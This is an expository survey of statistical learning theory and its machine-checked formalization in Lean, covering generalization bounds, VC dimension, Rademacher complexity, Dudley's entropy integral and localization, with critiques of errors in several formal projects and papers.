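With labeled test data, Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a tighter bound. For 10,000 test images, a test error of 4.3% and δ = 0.05, it bounds the true error of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 5.5%, less than half of 12.4%. Göring and colleagues could also have tested the network directly on the fifth part, without the nearest-neighbor rule. The rule does help diagnose poor generalization. When they trained networks to push images of the same class apart in the hidden layers, training accuracy stayed near 100%, but both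 the rule and the network did badly on new images.

### Language models

The main difficulty with text is that tokens depend on earlier ones. Whole documents could be treated as independent examples, but there are too few of them, since modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the average loss on the next token given the text before it, using an inequality that allows this dependence.

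In a typical worked example with 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and weights rounded to 3 bits, the expected loss is at most about 1.8 above a training loss of around 2. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A loss of 2 is equivalent to guessing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to guessing among about 45, so the bound is loose but much better than guessing among all 50,000.

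*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter descriptions. A student model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, and a teacher model selects which of them the student trains on. Anyone who knows the seed and the selections can rebuild the student by repeating its training. The selections take few bits when student and teacher nearly agree, so the description doesn't necessarily grow with the number of parameters. It comes to about 1 bit per parameter for models trained with the best balance of size and data. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, using 1 bit per parameter instead of 3 would reduce the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7, ignoring the effect of rounding.

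The bound of Finzi and colleagues covers only how well the model would predict the next token if that token were drawn again in a context from the training data. It does not cover new documents, or whether the model's answers are true or safe.

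## VC dimension and the fundamental theorem of statistical learning

MLCert's bound grows with the number of functions in the hypothesis class, so it is useless for infinite classes, such as networks with real-valued weights. But on any m inputs, even infinitely many functions with two labels produce at most 2ᵐ labelings, and often far fewer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced a way to count these labelings in 1968. Their work led to the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which states that a class of functions with two labels is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Blumer and colleagues proved the theorem in 1989. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a Lean 4 project from the Indian Institute of Science, has contained a machine-checked version since April 2026.

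### Shattering and the growth function

A class shatters a set of points if its functions produce every possible labeling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labelings that the class produces on any m points.

Each interval on the real line defines a function that labels the points inside it 1 and all other points 0. These functions shatter any two points, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither. They cannot shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

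On 100 points, an interval selects either a run of consecutive points or no points. There are 100 · 101/2 = 5,050 such runs, so Π(100) = 5,051, while the total number of subsets is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The VC dimension of a class does not always match its number of parameters. Intervals have two parameters, their endpoints, and VC dimension 2, but the functions that return 1 wherever sin(ωx) is positive have a single parameter, ω, and infinite VC dimension.

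### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

If a class has VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma states that

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For intervals on 100 points the right side is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051, so the lemma is exact here. For m > d + 1 the sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ, which is easier to use but gives about 18,473 in this case. The growth function is therefore either 2ᵐ for every m or at most a polynomial in m.

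The lemma follows from the fact that any N different labelings of m points shatter at least N subsets of those points, counting the empty set. This fact has a short proof by induction on m. Any point x splits the labelings into those that give it 0 and those that give it 1. By induction, each group shatters at least as many subsets of the remaining points as it has labelings. If both groups shatter the same subset T, then all the labelings together shatter both T and T with x added. The total number of shattered subsets is therefore at least the sum of the two groups' counts, which is at least N. Since no shattered subset has more than d points, N is at most the number of subsets with d points or fewer, which is the sum in the lemma.

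Mathlib includes this lemma for finite families of finite sets as `card_shatterer_le_sum_vcDim`, so *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* is wrong to report that Mathlib contains no theory of shattering. *PAC Learning Theorems*, part of the Lean project's documentation, describes how the project uses the lemma.

The Lean project's Sauer–Shelah bound is in `sauer_shelah_quantitative`, for a finite set of inputs. The theorem named `sauer_shelah` states only that Π(m) is at most some number, which is true of any class. The documentation labels this theorem trivially true, but the project's English text still links the lemma to it, so readers can easily find the wrong version.

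*Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (Krapp and Wirth, 2024) starts the sum in the Sauer–Shelah bound at C(m, 1) instead of C(m, 0). For intervals on 100 points, this gives 5,050, one less than the true number. The error doesn't affect the paper's main result, which only needs polynomial growth.

### From finite VC dimension to learning

The proof establishes uniform convergence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. The required number of examples must not depend on the distribution. If a learner then chooses a function with the lowest training error, that function's true error is at most 2ε above the best in the class, or at most ε if some function in the class fits all the data.

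The union bound over labelings does not work directly, because two functions can agree on the whole training sample and still have different true errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by replacing the true error with the error on a second "ghost" sample of the same size, which exists only in the proof.

Suppose the training error of some function h differs from its true error by more than ε. If m is at least 2/ε², then with probability at least ½ the error of h on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its true error, so its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. This step, called symmetrization, shows that the probability that uniform convergence fails is at most twice the probability that some function's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

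All 2m examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping any training example with the corresponding ghost example does not change any probabilities. One can therefore fix the 2m examples first and then toss a coin for each pair to decide which example belongs to which sample.

On the fixed examples, the class produces at most Π(2m) labelings, and the union bound now only has to cover these. For a single labeling, the difference between the two errors is an average of m terms, each −1, 0 or 1 with a random sign. By Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds ε/2 in size with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/8). Altogether, uniform convergence fails with probability at most

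4 · Π(2m) · e^(−mε²/8)

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(2m) grows only polynomially, so the exponential factor eventually makes this as small as desired.

For intervals with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 94,700 examples are enough. If some interval fits the data perfectly, the last step can be improved. A function can then have no training errors and at least εm/2 ghost errors only if every one of those coin tosses comes out the same way, so the bound becomes 2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2), and 1,161 examples suffice. A direct argument about the two ends of the interval, similar to the proof for decision stumps, shows that 210 are enough. The general theorem gives a looser bound, but it also covers classes whose errors have no simple shape.

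Krapp and Wirth bound the average of the largest gap between training and true error and then apply Markov's inequality, so the required sample size grows like 1/δ² instead of log(1/δ). For intervals, their formula requires about 713 million examples for the same ε and δ, though they do not aim for a tight bound.

### Why infinite VC dimension rules out learning

Suppose the class shatters some set of 2m points, and let D be the uniform distribution on them. A sample of m examples contains at most half of the points. If the labels come from fair coin tosses, each of the learner's predictions on the unseen points is wrong with probability ½, so its expected true error is at least ¼.

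Some labeling therefore gives this learner an expected error of at least 1/4, and because the class shatters the points, one of its functions produces that labeling. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, it is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no number of examples is enough to learn it with ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/7.

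The same idea gives a lower bound on the number of examples when d is finite. The comment on the Lean theorem in *PAC Learning Theorems* gives this bound as (d − 1)/(64ε), but the displayed statement has (d − 1)/2. For d = 101 and ε = 0.001, these bounds are 1,563 and 50 examples.

### An event that may have no probability

The proof uses the probability that some function in the class has very different errors on the two samples. For a single function, the set of sample pairs where this happens is measurable. The event for the whole class is the union of these sets over all its functions, and only countable unions of measurable sets are guaranteed to be measurable.

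For intervals this problem is easy to solve. On any finite sample, an interval with rational endpoints can produce the same labeling as any other interval, and there are only countably many intervals with rational endpoints. Other classes need a more general argument, which uses three kinds of sets:

- Borel sets are the sets that one can build from open sets with countable unions and complements.
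- Analytic sets are projections of Borel sets. For example, the shadow that a Borel set in the plane casts on a line is analytic. Every Borel set is analytic, but some analytic sets are not Borel.
- A set is null-measurable for a distribution if it differs from a Borel set only within a set of probability 0. It then has a well-defined probability, the same as that of the Borel set.

Krapp and Wirth examined the standard proofs for data with noisy labels and wrote out the measurability conditions used in them. The largest gap between true and training error, over all functions in the class, must be a measurable function of the sample, at least for large enough samples. The same must hold for the largest gap between the errors on two samples. Krapp and Wirth need these conditions because their proof averages both gaps, and they describe the conditions as minimal.

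*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that a weaker condition is enough if some function in the class produces the labels. The proof then uses just the one-sided event that some function's error on the ghost sample exceeds its training error by at least ε/2, and this event only has to be null-measurable.

Suppose a parameter θ, such as a list of network weights, selects the function, and the output is a measurable function of θ and the input together. The combinations of θ and two samples for which the function's ghost error is too large form a Borel set, because computing the errors on the two samples takes finitely many measurable operations. The bad event is the set of sample pairs that appear in such a combination for some θ, so it is a projection of a Borel set and therefore analytic. Analytic sets are null-measurable for every probability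 distribution, a classical fact that *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* proves in Lean in 416 lines.

Gupta also constructs a class that meets the weaker condition but fails the Borel one. Let A be a set of real numbers that is analytic but not Borel. The class contains the function that is always 0 and, for each a in A, the function that is 1 only at a. Suppose the correct label is always 0, the training sample is a single point x, and the ghost sample is a single point y. With ε = 1, the bad event happens exactly when y is in A and x differs from y, because the function that is 1 only at y is then right about x and wrong about y. Fix x at a point outside A. The bad event then happens exactly when y is in A, so A is a slice of the bad event. Every slice of a Borel set is Borel, and A is not, so the bad event is not Borel.

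The example shows that Borel measurability is unnecessary when the labels come from a function in the class. The project's website describes this result as correcting Krapp and Wirth, which is too strong, because their theorem remains true and also covers noisy labels, which the weaker condition does not. The comparison also uses a one-sided version of their condition.

The class in the example is also easy to learn. A learner that sees a point labeled 1 can identify the correct function, and if it sees none, it can answer 0 everywhere. According to Krapp and Wirth, most classes used in applications meet their stronger conditions. The distinction matters more when writing the proof in Lean. Gupta had to rework the part that turns the bad event into an integral, because the existing steps assumed a Borel set.

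### What the Lean theorem contains

According to the project's website, it has 21,522 lines, 354 theorems and 53 files, with no `sorry`. An AI system searched for the proofs under human guidance. According to *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, the only earlier attempt to formalize PAC learning with VC dimension was Google's formal-ml, a Lean 3 library Martin Zinkevich published in 2020. It remained incomplete, with one `sorry`. FormalSLT now also has uniform convergence bounds based on VC dimension, and bounds on how much worse the function with the lowest training error can be than the best function in the class.

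The English version of the theorem, in Formal Learning Theory Kernel's *The Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, lists nine conditions as equivalent, although a remark explains that the last is only an implication. The Lean theorem of the same name has a different list:

| Condition | English theorem | Lean theorem |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnable | Yes | Yes |
| Finite VC dimension | Yes | Yes |
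| Finite compression scheme | Yes | Yes, with side information |
| Limited growth function | Π(m) < 2ᵐ for some m | The Sauer–Shelah sum bounds Π(m) for some d and all m ≥ d |
| PAC learnable with noisy labels | Yes | No |
| Choosing the lowest training error works | Yes | No |
| Uniform convergence | Yes | No |
| Learnability "lifts" from finite subclasses | Yes | No |
| Finite Littlestone dimension | Implies PAC learnability | No |
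| Rademacher complexity tends to 0 at a rate that holds for all distributions | No | Yes |
| Bounds on the number of examples | No | PAC learnability implies them |

A compression scheme keeps a fixed number of training examples, sometimes with a few bits of side information, and reconstructs from them a function that fits the whole sample. For intervals, the smallest and largest points labeled 1 are enough. Rademacher complexity measures how well functions in a class can match random signs.

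The final statement omits uniform convergence, but the project proves separately that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence and that uniform convergence implies PAC learnability. The condition about finite subclasses is too vague to formalize as written because the English text does not define what it means for learnability to "lift".

The Lean theorem also assumes `MeasurableConceptClass`, a measurability condition on the class that the English theorem omits. It uses the definition of PAC learnability from *PAC Learning Criteria*, which is weaker than Krapp and Wirth's when the set of successful samples is not measurable.

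*PAC Learning Theorems* also records several statements that the project had to repair:

- One stated that the class of all labelings of a finite set is not PAC learnable. This is false, because a learner with enough examples can memorize the whole set.
- Another stated that there is a D such that, if D is a probability distribution, learning fails. One can satisfy this by choosing a D that is not a probability distribution at all.
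- An early lower bound stated only that some number is at most the required number of examples, which is true because 0 is.

Lean would have rejected any proof of the first statement, but it accepts correct proofs of the other two. Another theorem still has an unused assumption. It is supposed to show that a learner succeeds if it fits its data and its functions have short descriptions, but the proof never uses the description length and relies instead on finite VC dimension, which the theorem also assumes.

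### More than two labels

With three or more labels, a single number no longer describes how hard a class is to learn. The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of points for which we can choose two different labels per point so that the class contains every combination of them. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension uses a weaker condition. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a finite, nonempty set of labelings such that, for each labeling in the set and each point, another labeling in the set differs only at that point.

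Suppose a class labels two points in exactly six ways: 00, 01, 11, 12, 22 and 20. Each pair can be turned into another on the list by changing only its first label, or only its second, so the DS dimension is 2. The Natarajan dimension is only 1, because the list never contains all four combinations of two labels for the first point and two for the second. When only two labels are available, both dimensions equal the VC dimension.

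*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, from August 2026, determines how far above the best error in the class, L*, a learner must expect to end up after n examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the answer is

√(L* · N/n) + S/n

where N is the Natarajan dimension and S is the DS dimension. With N = 10 and n = 10,000, the first term is about 0.032 if L* is close to 1 but only 0.0032 if L* is 0.01. The better the best function is, the less the learner loses to chance.

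The Lean development has about 4,500 lines and adds no axioms, but it does not prove the whole formula. The learner uses one part of the data to build a finite family of candidates, a second to learn a short menu of plausible labels for each input, and a third to choose from the menu. Lean checks the argument about the third part and how the three combine. The guarantees for the first two come from earlier papers and are assumptions of the theorem. `#print axioms` does not list them because they are conditions in the theorem's statement, not axioms. The final calculation that leads to the formula is not formalized either.

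The Lean proof that no learner can do better is complete except for one earlier result, which it assumes, on the existence of a family of labelings with high DS dimension and Natarajan dimension at most 1. For two points, Lean checks a cycle of six labelings like the one above, so that case needs no unproved assumption. The formal proof is also slightly stronger than the paper version. In the hard examples, L* is the lowest error any classifier can reach, including classifiers outside the class.

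### Counting mistakes instead of examples

In each round of online learning, an opponent presents a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent reveals the correct one. The points need not come from a fixed distribution, and the only restriction on the opponent is that some function in the class must fit all the labels so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best learner makes against the best opponent. A class has dimension at least d + 1 if, for some point, the functions that label the point 0 and those that label it 1 both have dimension at least d.

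The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be infinite when the VC dimension is 1. Thresholds on the real line are an example, because an opponent who chooses the examples can keep halving the range of possible thresholds forever.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval*, found the exact Littlestone dimension of intervals on m points. For m ≥ 3 it is the larger of

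2⌊log₂(4(m + 1)/7)⌋ and 2⌊log₂(2(m + 1)/5)⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a sensor with 4,095 levels, this gives 22 mistakes. An obvious strategy is to answer 0 until the first point labeled 1 appears, and then to find each end of the interval by binary search. An opponent can force it into 23 mistakes, one for the first point and 11 for each end. An optimal learner must therefore sometimes answer 1 before it has seen any point with that label. In tests with random data, however, the obvious strategy made fewer mistakes on average than the optimal one.

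Lean checks the formula for every m and a generalization to unions of several intervals. Daga and Ramu did not formalize Littlestone's theorem, which relates the dimension to the number of mistakes. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contains a version of that theorem, so a proof that the two developments' definitions of the dimension agree could connect them.

### What the theorem gives for large networks

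Krapp and Wirth prove that for any fixed network design with two output classes and common activation functions, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, the class of all such networks is PAC learnable. The result covers every activation function definable with arithmetic, comparisons and exponentials, but it does not give the number of examples needed.

The formula from the symmetrization proof gives explicit sample sizes, but they are very large. For ε = 0.1, it requires about 8,600 examples per unit of VC dimension. Even an ε just below 1, which is no useful guarantee, requires about 44 per unit.

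A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of 1,000 units has a VC dimension of at least 1,001. Each unit can change the slope of the output at one point, so the network can pass through any values at 1,001 points and therefore shatters them. For ε = 0.1, this network, which has 3,001 weights and biases, would need at least 8.6 million examples.

For networks with low-precision weights, the VC bound can be looser than the finite-class bound, which counts functions. Shattering k points takes 2ᵏ different functions, so a network with B bits of parameters has a VC dimension of at most B. Bagnall and Stewart's 2-bit network has 15,944 bits of parameters, and with 240,000 training examples the finite-class bound gave ε ≈ 0.15. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a digit is a 7, the VC bound gives ε ≈ 1.5 if we take the network's VC dimension to be 15,944.

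Better constants would help, but the converse limits how much. If a network can fit every labeling of 100,000 images, then for any training method that uses 50,000 examples, there is a labeling of those images for which the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof finds this labeling among random ones, in which the labels of some images reveal nothing about the rest. Photographs of cats and dogs are not labeled at random, and a large network may do very well on them. The network's VC dimension is the same in both cases because it depends only on the functions the network can compute.

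## Rademacher complexity, entropy integrals and faster rates

The VC dimension ignores the size of a network's weights and applies only to functions with two labels. Counting labelings doesn't work for real-valued functions such as f(x) = wx, because varying w can give infinitely many outputs on a single input. Counting only the signs of the outputs would treat w = 0.01 and w = 100 as the same, although the squared loss depends on how far an output is from its target. Learning theory therefore measures classes of real-valued functions in other ways, and several teams have proved theorems about these measures in Lean since 2025.

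### Matching random signs

Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a fair coin for each one to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F is

R̂(F) = E max |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)|

where the maximum (or least upper bound) runs over all functions f in F, and E averages over the coin tosses. It is large if, for most patterns of signs, some function in the class follows the pattern. The Rademacher complexity Rₙ(F) is the average of R̂(F) over samples of n inputs.

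Suppose F contains the functions f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ 1, and the inputs are 1 and 2. If the two signs are equal, the maximum is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. If they differ, it is 0.5. Each case has probability ½, so R̂(F) = 1. Limiting |w| to 0.1 or dividing the inputs by 10 reduces this to 0.1. Neither change affects the VC dimension of the functions' signs.

However, R̂ does not depend on the labels. If a class with outputs between −1 and 1 can reproduce every pattern of signs on the inputs, then R̂ = 1, the largest possible value. A network that can fit any labeling of its training images therefore gets no useful bound unless one restricts the class, for example by limiting the weights.

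### A bound for every function in the class

In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) proved the main theorem about this measure. Here each f in F gives the loss of one predictor on an example, and all values lie between −b and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

|sample average of f − expected value of f| ≤ 2Rₙ(F) + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

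For b = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.03.

Let G be the largest gap on the left over all f in F. The proof first shows that G is probably close to its average, using McDiarmid's inequality. If changing the i-th of n independent inputs changes a function g by at most cᵢ, this inequality states that

P(g − E g ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/Σcᵢ²)

The proof tracks the expected value of g as the inputs are revealed one at a time. The i-th input changes this value by an amount Δ that has mean 0 and lies in a range of length cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean of e^(sΔ) by e^(s²cᵢ²/8). Multiplying these bounds and choosing the best s gives the result.

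Replacing one example changes each sample average, and therefore G, by at most 2b/n. The squares of these n bounds sum to 4b²/n, so G exceeds its average by ε with probability at most exp(−nε²/(2b²)). Setting this equal to δ gives the last term of the bound. Symmetrization with a ghost sample, as in the proof for VC dimension, shows that the average of G is at most 2Rₙ(F).

Computing Rₙ(F) requires knowing the distribution. The documentation of the team's library, auto-res' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, also lists bounds that use R̂ on the observed sample.

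For an uncountable class, G might not be measurable. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to classes whose parameters have a countable dense subset and whose outputs vary continuously with the parameters. For a ReLU network with real weights, the rational weights are such a subset, and the largest gap over them equals the largest gap over all weights. This argument is simpler than Gupta's, which uses analytic sets, but it covers fewer classes. For example, it doesn't cover the 0–1 loss of a network, because that loss jumps when the network's output changes sign.

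A standard remedy is to replace the jump in the 0–1 loss with a slope. Let z = y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The ramp loss is 1 for z ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at z = γ, and stays there. It is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. By a result called contraction, it therefore multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ, provided the complexity is defined without an absolute value. auto-res lists contraction for finite classes, and FormalSLT also includes it.

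### Linear predictors with many inputs

Sonoda and colleagues applied their theorem to linear predictors f(x) = w · x. Suppose w has length at most W and every input has length at most X. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of v = Σσᵢxᵢ, so the maximum is W|v|/n. The average of |v|² is Σ|xᵢ|², because the products of different signs average to 0. Therefore

R̂ ≤ WX/√n

With W = 10, X = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1 however many entries d the inputs have, whereas the VC dimension of linear classifiers grows with d.

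Another version limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights to W and the absolute value of each input entry to X. The best w then puts all of W on one entry, positive or negative, so only 2d choices matter. The bound becomes WX√(2 ln(2d)/n), which is about 0.054 for W = X = 1, d = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000. For the same inputs, the first bound could be as large as 10, because an input with a million entries of size 1 has length 1,000.

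### Covering numbers and chaining

Few classes allow such a direct calculation. A more general method is to count the functions needed to approximate all the others. The distance between two functions on a sample is the root mean square of the differences between their outputs. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the class, and ln N(ε) is the metric entropy of the class.

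Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, formalized covering numbers as part of a project called *AI4SLT*. It has about 30,000 lines, most of which an AI agent wrote from human plans. One of its theorems states that a ball of radius R in d dimensions satisfies

N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2R/ε)ᵈ

For d = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the metric entropy is therefore at most about 304.

The simplest way to use a cover is to replace every function with the center of its ball, which leaves finitely many functions. Shrinking the balls makes this replacement more accurate but leaves more functions. Chaining uses balls of many sizes instead of choosing one size.

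Let X_t be a random quantity for each t in the class, such as the average of f(xᵢ) multiplied by random signs. The proof requires differences between these quantities to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that for every λ,

E exp(λ(X_s − X_t)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²d(s, t)²/2)

where d(s, t) is the distance between s and t. If D is at least the diameter of the class, one picks covers with radii D, D/2, D/4 and so on. A path leads from a fixed starting point to a center in the coarsest cover, then to a center in the next, and so on to any chosen function. A step from radius D/2ᵏ to the next has length at most D/2ᵏ. If the next cover has M centers, the largest of these steps adds at most σ · (D/2ᵏ) · √(2 ln M) to X on average. Later steps are more numerous but shorter. Adding them up gives Dudley's entropy integral:

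E sup X_t ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫₀ᴰ √(ln N(ε)) dε

Here sup is the least upper bound over the class, and X is 0 at the starting point. Zhang and colleagues choose each center to be the one nearest to the next finer center. This gives a smaller constant than the choice in some textbooks, where each center is near the final function and the steps can be 1.5 times as long.

The constant is still large. For linear functions with 100 independent weights and root mean square at most 1 on 10,000 inputs, the largest average product of output and standard normal noise is about 0.1 in expectation. Dudley's integral with the covering bound above gives about 2.3, even when it includes only radii below 1, which is enough because a single ball of radius 1 covers the class.

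Dudley bounds for Rademacher complexity often stop the integral at a chosen radius α > 0:

R̂ ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, from α to c/2

where c is the largest distance from a function in the class to 0, and R̂ omits the absolute value. Sonoda and colleagues prove a bound of this kind.

In a paper dated February 3, 2026, Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the first formalization of Dudley's theorem for sub-Gaussian processes in Lean 4. The March 2025 paper by Sonoda and colleagues was about Rademacher complexity, and the conference version (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on July 16, 2026, added Dudley's integral to the title. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues claim priority only for the Rademacher analysis and call Zhang and colleagues' Dudley proof independent, so the two claims do not conflict. The publication dates fit Zhang and colleagues' claim but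 do not show which team finished its code first. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is also more general, because random signs are only one source of sub-Gaussian differences.

### Concentration with unbounded noise

McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on the effect of each input. Regression data often have normally distributed noise, which has no such limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove that if f has Lipschitz constant L and X is a list of independent standard normal numbers, then

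P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²))

The bound does not depend on how many numbers are in the list. For example, a vector of 10,000 standard normal numbers has a Euclidean length of about 100. Since this length has Lipschitz constant 1 as a function of the vector, it differs from its average by 3 or more with probability at most 2.3%.

The Lean proof starts from the Efron–Stein inequality. For a function Z of independent variables, it states that

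Var(Z) ≤ Σᵢ E[(Z − E⁽ⁱ⁾Z)²]

where E⁽ⁱ⁾ averages over the i-th variable and keeps the others fixed. For a sum of independent variables, both sides are equal. Zhang and colleagues reuse the machinery from this proof in the next step, the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality:

Ent(f²) ≤ 2 E|∇f|², where Ent(g) = E[g ln g] − E[g] ln E[g]

The proof starts with a version for random signs. By the central limit theorem, the sum of n random signs divided by √n approaches a normal variable, which gives the inequality in one dimension. The inequality then extends to any number of dimensions without increasing the constant, by a theorem that bounds the entropy of many variables by a sum of one-variable entropies.

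To get from entropy to probabilities, they apply the inequality to e^(λf/2). This gives

Ent(e^(λf)) ≤ (λ²L²/2) · E e^(λf)

Let H(λ) = (1/λ) ln E e^(λf). Its derivative is Ent(e^(λf))/(λ² E e^(λf)), which is at most L²/2, and H tends to E f as λ tends to 0. So E e^(λ(f − E f)) is at most e^(λ²L²/2), and the best choice of λ gives the stated bound.

This argument needs a gradient, but a Lipschitz function may not be differentiable everywhere. The proof therefore replaces f with a smooth approximation that has the same Lipschitz constant, then lets the approximation error go to 0. Textbooks often skip this step.

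### Faster rates near the best function

In the regression theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the data are yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + σwᵢ, where f* is an unknown function in the class, the wᵢ are independent standard normal numbers and σ is the noise level. Least squares picks the function f̂ with the smallest sum of squared errors. Let g = f̂ − f*, and let ‖g‖ be the root mean square of g on the inputs. Because f̂ fits the data at least as well as f*,

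‖g‖² ≤ (2σ/n) Σᵢ wᵢg(xᵢ)

For linear functions with d independent weights and ‖g‖ ≤ δ, the average (1/n) Σ wᵢg(xᵢ) can reach about δ√(d/n). Knowing only that ‖g‖ ≤ 1, one can bound the squared error by about 2σ√(d/n). Using the actual distance δ = ‖g‖ instead gives δ² ≤ 2σδ√(d/n), and therefore δ² ≤ 4σ²d/n. This technique, called localization, considers only functions near the best one.

Ignoring constants and taking σ = 1, the two rates for d = 100 are:

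| Examples | √(d/n) | d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Without localization, an error of 0.01 would need a million examples instead of 10,000.

The proof cannot assume in advance that f̂ is close to f*. It instead looks for a radius δ* at which the average largest noise term, 𝒢(δ), satisfies 𝒢(δ*)/δ* ≤ δ*/(2σ). The class must be star-shaped around f*, meaning that it contains all functions on the line between f* and any of its members. Then 𝒢(δ)/δ never increases with δ, so the condition also holds at every larger radius. For every t ≥ δ*, the Lean theorem gives

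‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ 16tδ* with probability at least 1 − exp(−ntδ*/(2σ²))

In the linear example, δ* = 2σ√(d/n) works. With t = δ*, the theorem bounds the error by 64σ²d/n, which is 0.64 for d = 100, n = 10,000 and σ = 1. The actual average error of least squares is σ²d/n = 0.01, so the bound has the right rate but is 64 times too large.

Zhang and colleagues also state the linear result as a separate Lean theorem, but the order of its quantifiers makes it much weaker than the English version. The theorem fixes n, the data model and the estimator before stating that constants C₁ and C₂ exist such that the error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r), where r is the rank of the input matrix. The constants may therefore depend on n, and any estimator, however bad, would satisfy the conclusion with a large enough C₁. A user can still recover the true rate from the general theorem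 above, which has explicit constants. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026), on what training reveals about its examples, avoids this problem because its Lean statements give explicit constants, although its English theorem only asserts that suitable ones exist.

For more weights than examples, Zhang and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights to R. Suppose each input feature has root mean square at most 1. Every function in the class is then an average over random draws from 2d + 1 simple functions: zero, and plus or minus R times each feature. An average of k draws has an expected squared distance of at most R²/k from the target, so some list of k draws is at least that close. Taking k = R²/ε², rounded up, gives

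N(ε) ≤ (2d + 1)ᵏ

For d = 1,000,000, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the metric entropy is at most about 1,450, while the bound for a ball in d dimensions gives about 3 million. The resulting error rate is of order R√(ln d/n). The paper lists the covering bound among its main formal results, but not a theorem for this rate. Using the covering bound in Dudley's integral requires another bound for small ε, because the integral of 1/ε down to 0 is infinite.

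These theorems measure the error at the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite a textbook result to extend them to new inputs, but that result is not on the list either. Sonoda and colleagues' theorem has a slower rate, but it covers new examples directly and does not assume normal noise or that the class contains the true function.

Classification allows a similar gain when the best error is small, as in the earlier rate for more than two labels. A Lean theorem used to prove that rate, in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, bounds the learner's error by

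L + 12√(LΓ) + 20Γ

where L is the error of a comparison classifier and Γ is a complexity term that falls roughly like 1/n.

### Assumptions that textbooks leave out

Zhang and colleagues had to state several conditions in Lean that textbooks usually omit. For example, the largest noise term over a class must be integrable, so that its average exists. Lean defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so without this condition 𝒢(δ) could be 0 for a class with enormous noise terms, and the proof would fail.

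The values in a supremum must also be bounded, because Lean defines the supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers as 0. Similarly, the project's definition of metric entropy returns 0 if no finite cover exists. The Dudley theorem therefore requires a finite cover for every radius, since the integral could otherwise be 0 for a class that is too large to cover.

The general regression theorem also requires the class to contain a function at distance exactly √(tδ*) from f*. If every function is closer than that, the conclusion is obviously true, but the Lean theorem does not apply and the user has to handle the case separately.

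Linear functions satisfy the continuity and integrability conditions automatically. Someone who applies the theorems to a new class has to prove them.

### Which networks the theorems cover

A ReLU network with a fixed architecture, bounded weights and bounded inputs meets the conditions of Sonoda and colleagues' theorem if the loss is continuous. The theorem's bound contains the network's Rademacher complexity, which needs a separate bound. This is easy to find for the small network a · max(0, x) + c · max(0, −x), because its output is linear in a and c. If |x| ≤ 1 and a² + c² ≤ 4, the linear-predictor bound gives 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples. The same method works for any network in which training changes only the last layer.

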